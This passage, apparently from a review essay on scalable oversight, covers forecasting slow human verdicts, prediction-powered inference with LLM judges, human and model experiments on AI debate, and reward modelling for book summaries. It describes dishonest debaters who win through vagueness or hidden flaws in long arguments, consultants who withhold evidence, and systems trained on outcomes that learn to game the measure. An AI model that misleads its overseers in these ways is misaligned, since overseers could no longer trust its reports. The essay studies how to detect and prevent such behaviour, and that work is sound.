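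The second study used the method on questions that could not be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks estimating American COVID-19 deaths, first with no new policy and then under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The two teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, over 40,000.

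The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The two teams had made the same mistake independently, and the scoring rewarded them for it. If a member had privately expected 380,000 deaths in 2020 but thought the other team would settle near 280,000, she would have earned most by reporting 280,000.

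The model that Karger and colleagues used to justify the method does not account for this problem, because it assumes that each forecaster receives a noisy signal centred on the truth, so that errors differ from person to person and average out. If every signal is too low by the same amount, everyone's best forecast is too low by that amount, and comparing the groups will not reveal the error. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

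A shared error in the total doesn't necessarily make the ranking of policies wrong, because the researchers subtracted one forecast from another. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters also rated the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues pointed out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Agreement between the teams doesn't show that this rating was right, because they may have made the same mistake.

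*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommended the method for long-range risks, where waiting for the outcome is pointless. Shared error is most dangerous on such questions, since forecasters have no record of past outcomes to correct them. Having a careful evaluator audit some of the questions would help, but perhaps less than expected. Consider a forecaster who knows that 10% of the questions will be audited, but not which ones, and whose prizes all depend on squared error. Her best answer lies only a tenth of the way from what she expects the other group to say to what she expects the evaluator to conclude. To move her halfway, each audited question would have to pay nine times as much as each of the others.

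### Correcting an average with a few slow verdicts

So far the slow verdicts have served to motivate forecasters. They can also be used to correct the forecasts, even when the forecaster is a language model that needs no motivation. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give its simplest form:

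estimate = (average prediction on the items without slow verdicts) + (average of slow verdict minus prediction on the items with them).

Suppose there are 10,100 claims, each with a predicted probability of being true that took little effort to produce. Experts investigate 100 of them, chosen at random, and give their own probabilities, which are on average 0.07 lower than the predictions for those claims. The predictions for the other 10,000 claims average 0.62, so the corrected estimate of the average probability experts would give is 0.62 − 0.07 = 0.55.

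The gain is in precision. If the experts' answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.4/√100, or 0.04. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.35 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of

√(0.35²/10,000 + 0.2²/100) ≈ 0.02.

This halves the uncertainty. To do as well with expert answers alone, the researchers would have needed nearly 400 of them.

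Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, the 100 expert answers. Increasing the number of predictions from 10,000 to a million would reduce the standard error only from 0.0203 to 0.0200. The accuracy of the predictions limits how much expert labour they can save, however many there are. With these figures, they can reduce it by at most a factor of four, the ratio of 0.4² to 0.2². Reducing it by a factor of 100 would require prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. Predictions as accurate as those of the best algorithm in the Fermi study would have saved only about 29% of the slow judgements.

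Bad predictions can make the estimate worse than one based on the experts' answers alone. In the example, the predictions correlate with the experts' answers at about 0.87. If the correlation were 0.3, subtracting the predictions would add more noise than it removed, and the standard error would rise to about 0.045. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is about 0.34, and the standard error falls to 0.038, slightly lower than without predictions.

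The correction works only if the investigated claims are representative of the others, so this method also needs a random audit. Claims can have different chances of being investigated, as long as the researchers know those chances and none is zero. If they investigate hard claims with probability 10% and easy ones with probability 1%, each error on an easy claim should count ten times as much as an error on a hard one. But if experts skip the claims they find confusing, and confusing claims are more often false, the estimate will be wrong. Song and colleagues showed with data on house prices that missing answers of this kind bias every method they tried, including the one that uses only the measured prices.

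Researchers must also avoid training the predictor on the same slow verdicts that they use to correct it. A model makes unusually small errors on its own training examples, so the correction comes out too small and the margin of error too narrow. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapts the method for researchers with no other labels to train on. It trains several models on different subsets of the labels and checks each model only against labels it was not trained on. In the paper's tests, this was consistently more powerful than setting aside one fixed part of the labels for training.

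The correction doesn't make any single prediction more reliable, because it lowers every prediction by the same amount, 0.07 in the example. A claim predicted at 0.90 becomes 0.83, but the error still has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the expert might easily have said 0.5. The correction can even go in the wrong direction for some claims. For example, the predictions might be 0.20 too high for claims about wages and 0.06 too low for claims about law. A reader can use the average to decide how far to trust a whole book, but deciding whether to repeat one of its claims still requires a good prediction for that claim, or an expert. Training an AI system with a separate reward for each answer also requires good individual predictions, because the correction shifts all the rewards by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

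### AI judges checked against a few experts

In 2025 and 2026, many researchers applied the method to evaluating language models, where they want an average rating and human ratings are expensive. A second language model, called an LLM judge, rates thousands of answers for accuracy or helpfulness, and people rate a small random share. Song and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medicine, where experts review some patients' records to decide who had a disease, and a model predicts the answer for the other patients.

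A large number of AI ratings can make a false result look reliable. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and an AI judge passes 95% of their correct answers. It also passes 10% of the first model's wrong answers, but 20% of the second's, because the second model writes more fluently. The judge will pass 69.5% of the first model's answers and 72.5% of the second's. With 10,000 answers from each, this three-point difference is more than four standard errors, although neither model is better. People need to check each model's answers separately, because a single correction for the pooled answers would leave the gap in place.

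*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also corrects for AI judges' systematic errors, but uses maximum likelihood, which finds the values that best explain the observed ratings, within set limits on how bad the judge can be. These limits can make the estimate more precise when there are few human ratings, but may bias it if they are wrong. The basic correction doesn't need such limits because it relies only on the random sample.

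Other work concerns comparisons between many models. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the correction to evaluations of rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) offers a way to keep a ranking's margins of error valid when researchers use the results so far to choose what people judge next. Choosing this way saves human effort, because researchers can skip pairs where one model is already clearly better and focus on pairs that still look close. However, the human sample then depends on its own earlier results, so the simple formula no longer applies. Most earlier methods assumed that researchers choose what to show people without looking at those results.

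*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which comes with software, covers how to work out how many expert answers such a study needs. The formula above gives a rough estimate. With the earlier figures, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 460 expert answers alongside the 10,000 predictions, or 1,600 without them. If each answer takes an expert five hours, the predictions save about 5,700 hours of expert work but still leave 2,300. If the experts share a prejudice, the correction will move the AI's average towards that prejudice.

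## From 2019: human judges who hear opposing arguments

Debate aims to make a careful judge more accurate, whereas forecasts of her conclusions reproduce her mistakes. The 2018 proposal left open whether people judge well enough for the honest debater to win. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued that researchers could start testing this without waiting for better AI. No language model of the time could debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all three parts, with two experts on a subject debating and someone who knows little about it judging. Because the result would depend on human reasoning and its biases, they wanted AI laboratories to hire people trained to study both.

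### The flaw that nobody can find

OpenAI ran debates between people over the next year, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described them in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Dishonest debaters did well by being vague. They could use a term loosely, wait for the attack, and then explain that they had meant something else. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has not heard the attack, so it doesn't know which meaning will turn out to be convenient. (A laboratory can copy an AI debater in this way, though not a person.)

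The team had no such remedy for a second problem, which Barnes described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false, but each step looks fine to him. If he has to pick one step to challenge, he has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. Otherwise, the judge sees Alice's step survive the challenge and probably sides with her. The guarantee in the original proposal's prime-counting game held only because Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was false.

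Bob could tell the judge that an argument this long probably has a flaw. He may well be right, since if each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that they all are is only 37%. But a liar can say the same about any sound argument of that length, and a judge who distrusts all long arguments will never learn anything that requires one. Questioning Alice may not help either, since she doesn't know where the mistake is.

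Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater splits the claim into parts and the other gives a probability for each part, so the second debater can express doubt without locating the error. Their proof assumes stability, which means roughly that small changes in those probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. The result is theoretical, and experiments with human judges since 2020 have mostly used arguments far too short for this kind of flaw to go unnoticed.

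### Debates about a text that the judge cannot read

From 2022, researchers mostly tested debate with hard multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long stories and articles. The debaters knew the text but the judge did not, much as in the 2018 cat-or-dog game.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, although extracts that people had selected from it did help. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up the same year, but this made no difference.

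Michael and colleagues got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges saw none of the passage except short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The team compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. The honest debater had made a mistake in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, and the expert had kept relevant evidence from the judge in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. With more skill, debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but consultants would hide evidence more often.

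*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were 88% accurate, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker models acting as judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more readily whether or not the consultant was right.

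By early 2024, debate seemed to work whenever the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested questions without a hidden text, using only models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. It also beat asking the judge directly on questions about a hidden text, but did not consistently do so on other questions, such as mathematics and general knowledge.

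The hidden text probably matters because the right quotation more or less proves the point, as a revealed pixel did in the 2018 image game. A judge who has read nothing also starts near chance, so almost any honest information will help. The contrast between Parrish's results and Michael's is harder to interpret because the exchanges also differed in length and in how much the judge could take part.

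### COVID-19 claims and people with opinions

Judges often already have opinions about vaccines, unlike about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. From 650 candidates, the team chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics.

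A judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident she was. She then had three rounds with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which played either two debaters or one consultant. She could question them, and they cited reference sources that the team had supplied. Then she answered again. Each session took about 11 minutes, and there were 448 of each type. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

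| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Overall, debate had a ten-point advantage over a lone consultant. Rahman and colleagues stress that the advantage was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), but both groups gained about seven points from debate. The advantage differed because the consultant made mainstream judges worse and sceptics slightly better. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics is also uncertain, because the paper gives its p-value as below 0.01 in a caption but as 0.2, not statistically significant, in the text.

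The overall figure also warrants some caution because the same people judged several debates each, so the 448 debates are not independent observations. The two sets of judges were also not quite the same, since the reported averages of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per participant imply that about 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. Their accuracy beforehand was similar, which is reassuring.

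Confidence improved less than accuracy. The Brier score after debate was 0.231, only a little better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. After consultancy it was much worse, at 0.335.

### An adviser who is usually right

In most comparisons between debate and consultancy, the experimenter randomly assigns the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is fair to debate, where one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer. But it is unrealistic, because few people would keep using an adviser who was wrong half the time.

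The counts in Rahman and colleagues' paper make it possible to estimate how much this matters. When the consultant argued for the truth, about 84% of judges ended up right. When it argued for a falsehood, about 37% did, and of the judges who had been right beforehand and heard a wrong consultant disagree, half changed their minds. If the consultant is right with probability c, the expected accuracy is therefore

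0.84c + 0.37(1 − c).

This exceeds debate's 70% once c is above about 0.7. On these figures, a consultant that argued for what it believed and was right three times out of four would leave judges slightly more accurate than a debate would. If the judges knew its record, they would presumably trust it more, and the gap would grow. Debate would still be safer when the consultant was wrong, which matters a great deal if a system might deliberately mislead people.

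Kenton and colleagues tested a version of this, called open consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own side. With model judges, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, but it did better when the adviser had picked the wrong answer.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put the same problem to people in *Confirmation bias*. In the first of two studies, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and were told that it was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. People spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

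The judges were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. That is a large gain, but the model itself was right 75% of the time, so on average they would have done better by copying its first answer. Those who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments' effect on the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis, but its result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

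In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat. In another 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together an answer from its replies to different questions. Both strategies depend on the model being inconsistent, so they would help a judge less against a model that lied competently or was consistently mistaken.

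### More research, more confidence in the wrong answer

Seven minutes with no outside sources may have been too little, so the second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people about 20 minutes of web research per question. The team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, gave a second probability, did their research and gave a final one. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

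The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. In the first wave of participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. This may be partly due to the quality of the suggested questions, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the best researchers' scores, but their results do show that a non-expert can find the right answer to most of these questions in 20 minutes with a search engine.

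More worryingly, people were surer of the AI's answer after doing their research than they had been after reading it, even when it was wrong. Participants in the second wave, who received $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer to a legal question may state several rules correctly and then misapply one. Someone who looks up the rules will find that they are all real and may count each as evidence for the answer, although the right answer would have included the same rules.

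Some deference is reasonable when the adviser is known to be right three times out of four, but a person's estimate after reading the answer already includes it. Good research after that should, on average, make her less sure of the wrong answers. Here it didn't, although it did raise confidence more when the AI was right.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which had reported that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Researchers often cite this result as evidence that a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, although the study did not involve debate. In the reanalysis, conversations about factual questions averaged 4.5 turns when people answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. The gap was wider in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered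 by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

A person who uses her own answer when she knows it and the model's otherwise can be right more often than either would be alone, even if she never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, so that she is right 60% of the time alone. The model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the others. Together they are right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question she knows.

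The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern whatever strategy people used. On reading comprehension, the length of the conversation made no difference.

### 507 judges and ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments, with 507 people, and reported it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including exoplanets, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each judge saw one pair. For example, a judge first said whether humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, then chose between two more specific statements. One was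 that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and decided that the idea was not viable.

Next she read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and chose again. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Judges in the consultancy condition exchanged messages with a single copy, which argued for one of the statements. The judges had no hidden text to ask about and were instructed not to look anything up.

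Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered, before going on to discuss it with other people or with two language models. Their answers before that discussion are therefore further tests of debate. Here the percentages of people who changed their minds, as Carro and colleagues report them, appear as numbers of people:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
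|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where accuracy rose by 16 points to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). Much of that rise was from well below chance up to chance. The final accuracy is 53 people out of 92, and coin tosses would produce a result at least that far from half about 18% of the time.

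The low starting point is largely due to the study's design. The researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, and where the split was uneven they randomly removed people from the larger group. They also wrote each false statement to fit the false belief. Only 20% of the judges who began with a false belief chose the right specific statement before the debate, and 44% chose it afterwards. Judges who began with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. If four judges had held the true belief for every one who held the false belief, the same rates would have raised overall accuracy from 53% to 65%.

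Because the debate group started with a low score, its improvement could also be regression to the mean. If the group was unlucky the first time, its score could rise even if the debate only made people guess again. The changes of mind are good evidence against that explanation. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 35% switched to the right answer, whereas only 11% of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. Consultancy looks much more like guessing again, since 41% of those who started out wrong and 44% of those who started out right changed their answers.

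The other two groups who saw debates did not improve significantly after correction, but the three groups combined did. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% were right after it, which is clearly above chance. Fifty-eight people switched towards the truth and 25 switched away from it, a difference with a p-value below 0.001 on a simple test. The most likely effect is therefore about ten percentage points, which is smaller than the 16 in the abstract but better supported.

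The comparison with consultancy is weaker, because only 80 people were in that condition. The difference between debate's combined accuracy of 58.6% and consultancy's 48.8% has a p-value of roughly 0.1. Besides the number of advisers, the conditions differed in that judges questioned the consultant themselves but only read the debate. Carro and colleagues also ran them as separate experiments with different rates of pay, so the participants may have differed too. The contrast in confidence is clearer. Confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy, and by 10 points after debate alone.

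Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, they might read about the American ban and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, and Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. However, the corrected p-value is 1.0, and the uncorrected value would be about 0.14. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

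They also point out that accuracy was nearly the same as for judges who answered the question debated. But the margin of error on that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is consistent with both complete transfer and none. An experiment would need roughly 300 people to have an 80% probability of distinguishing 58% accuracy from chance.

The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert verified them. For example, the key counts as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and as false the alternative that nobody has achieved this yet. A judge who knows that surgeons cannot yet transplant a printed heart or kidney could reasonably choose the alternative, and the experiment would record her as holding a false belief.

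### Measuring opinions first, and other choices of design

These studies disagree partly because they set the judge different tasks:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Recchia and colleagues, second study | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per judge | Several | 4 | 48 | 1 |
| Time or length | About 11 minutes | About 7 minutes | About 20 minutes of research | Up to 600 words of debate |
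| Who picks the lone adviser's side | The experimenter | The model | The model | The experimenter |
| What the judge can consult | Sources the AI cites | The model | The web | The AI's arguments |

In all of these experiments, judges gave an opinion before hearing any arguments. Without that first opinion, an experimenter cannot distinguish judges who learned something from those who already knew the answer, or count those misled by a bad argument. The drawback is that judges who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Kenton and colleagues instead measured how well judges did when they answered directly, with no debate. This avoids the commitment but doesn't show who changed sides. An experiment could ask only a random half of the judges for a first answer, which would show who changed sides in that half and avoid the commitment in the other.

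Carro and colleagues gave each judge a single debate, which prevented one debate from influencing how she read the next. But this design counts a lucky guess as much as a sound judgement, so it needs many people. Judges who see several debates each provide more information and can learn from practice. That may be closer to real use, where a laboratory would presumably train its judges and keep the good ones. In the freelancer study, the ten unaided researchers had very different scores, which suggests that selecting judges could matter more than choosing between debate and consultancy.

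### One judge or several

After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested majority voting by grouping 216 of the people who had seen debates into 72 panels of three, with each panel made up of people who had read about the same question. The majority was right in 43% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence raised these figures to 46% and 65%.

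If individuals are right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right 63% of the time, which is close to the final 62.5%. So voting adds about four points to the accuracy individuals reach after debate, but takes three times the labour. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence amounts to two panels out of 72, although confidence was somewhat informative. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about 28% of the verdicts. The panels reuse the same people's answers, so they are not further evidence that debate works.

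Discussion was less useful than voting. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. People who discussed the question with two language models, one arguing for each statement, went from 54.3% to 57.1% accuracy, a change well within the margin of error.

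Deliberation can make panels of similar models less accurate. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true general belief and others a false one. Forcing three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority tended to give way, and did so somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58% to 64%. Members of these mixed panels also had varied personas, such as different religions and political affiliations, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

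### When models do the judging

Using debate to train AI would take far more verdicts than people can give, so many researchers hope that weaker models can judge stronger ones. In the COVID-19 study, model judges did about as well as people or better. Rahman and colleagues report that after debate, human judges were 70.1% accurate, a model judge with no persona was 69.8% accurate, and models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

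Carro and colleagues found a more mixed picture, using the same debates that their human judges read:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

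Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's large decline were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, presumably from their training data, so a debate could do little to improve their answers but could lead them to abandon correct ones. The order of the arguments strongly affected the three small models at the bottom. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Averaging over both orders stops the order effect from favouring either debater, but it doesn't make the model a competent judge.

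To imitate people who start out mistaken, the researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. Unlike a person who is mistaken, a model that kept the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

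Debate can help models as well as people, and it helps both most when it supplies something they lack. In this experiment, the people were near chance before the debate, while the models were mostly already above 80%. Khan's model judges, which could not see the text, gained a great deal.

### How slow were these judgements?

All of these verdicts took longer than 30 seconds, but few involved much work. Six turns of 100 words come to 600 words at most, which an adult can read in about two and a half minutes. The COVID-19 sessions took about 11 minutes, including the judge's own questions. Only the freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues did anything resembling research, and they were checking a single answer from a model, with no opponent to point out its faults.

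In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one side says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A quick search would settle the matter, but the judges aren't allowed to search, so they have to decide which side sounds more believable. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive the truth is when judges can't check it. This is useful to know because people may be unable to check some future claims, but judges with time and sources to check the claims would be doing a different task.

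The problem that OpenAI ran into also can't arise in short debates. A 100-word turn can hold perhaps three or four steps of reasoning, and in most cases one of them is a plain factual claim that the other side denies, so the honest debater knows exactly where the falsehood is. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that debate would work for a proof, a safety analysis or a large computer program, where the honest side may know only that the conclusion is wrong.

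None of these experiments varied the judge's time while keeping the question and arguments the same, so they cannot show whether debate becomes more or less useful as judges take longer. More time might let judges check the honest side's evidence, but it might also let them collect support for whatever they believed first, as the freelancers seem to have done. An experiment could give different judges five minutes, an hour or a day on the same debates, with web access. Some of the debates could include long arguments in which the experimenters have planted one error without telling either debater where it is. The share of planted errors that debaters find, and how quickly it falls as the arguments get longer, would be the first direct measurement of how serious the problem of errors hidden in long arguments is.

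## From 2021: using slow judgements to train and test AI systems

In the experiments on debate with human judges, researchers used the verdicts only to evaluate the debate procedure. In training, verdicts are used as rewards, and the AI system changes in whatever way earns more reward. The judge's habits then matter as much as her average accuracy, because training will favour any answer that exploits them.

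### From a judgement to a reward

In the usual form of reward modelling, people choose the better of two outputs from a model, and the reward model learns to give every output a score, r, that fits these choices. In the standard formula, people prefer output A to output B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If three out of four people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher. People compare some of the new outputs, and the process repeats.

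Fresh labels are needed because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those people have already compared. Training changes how the model writes, and some of its new outputs may score well only because nobody has yet marked down anything similar. Engineers slow this drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A common version multiplies a small constant by the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an output has become. With a constant of 0.02, an output that is now 150 times likelier loses about 0.1 points.

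Training and testing AI systems on slow judgements can take tens of thousands of labels, which is not feasible if each one takes hours. Researchers have tried splitting each judgement into pieces that take a few minutes. More recently, they have had models make the judgements and looked for ways to help them judge well.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

OpenAI tried the first approach on novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, using labels from people who had not read them.

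A fixed program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each piece. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. It usually took two more rounds to reach a single summary of the book. The model could also see its summaries of earlier parts, so the pieces were less isolated than factored cognition requires.

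Labellers worked on one step at a time. They read what the model had read and compared summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, allowing for length. At the higher levels, they also looked for larger themes instead of lists of events. On the original text, reading a piece took about 2.5 minutes and each comparison took another 1.5. A labeller who made three comparisons per reading could average 2.3 minutes for each. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and summarising it took at least another hour. The labour behind 100,000 of the short labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

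The team trained the lowest level first because the levels above it work from the model's own summaries. Labellers agreed with one another less often about the next level up when those summaries were less coherent.

The team tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries received a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time. Human summaries sometimes received those scores too, but were much better on average. Whole-book summaries were also rated lower than the summaries from any of the separate steps, because the final summary contains the mistakes of every level below it.

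Some mistakes came from reading a passage out of context. When a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to be included in the first round of summaries. Ought's judges had similar trouble when a film review conveyed its opinion over a whole paragraph.

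The labelling rules made such mistakes hard to correct. Labellers compared each summary with its direct input, so a higher summary that repeated "marriage" from a lower one counted as accurate. The team considered letting labellers consult the original text but decided against it, partly because the model could take in only about 1,500 words at once. Later models can take in a whole novel, but a person checking the summary still needs 12 hours or help.

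Training on the upper levels also helped little. A model trained only on the opening section of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and the last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

This was still the first demonstration on a hard task that short judgements can train a system whose full output takes a day to judge. However, the program did all the splitting, which is easy for a book because the text comes in order. A choice between two transit systems has no such order, so somebody would first have to work out the right subquestions.

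### Rewarding steps or results

OpenAI's scheme rewarded each summary for its own quality, not for its effect on the finished book summary. Training therefore didn't reward a model for slanting an early summary to raise the final one's score, but it also didn't reward keeping a detail that would turn out to matter 200 pages later.

In the 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought called the two options in this choice outcome supervision and process supervision. Outcome supervision rewards a system for its results, regardless of method. Under process supervision, the system works through steps that people can understand, and people judge the steps. Ought argued that many important tasks have no outcome that anyone can measure in time, and that a system trained on a measurable outcome may learn to game the measure. It also expected outcome-based systems to be hard to replace once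 established.

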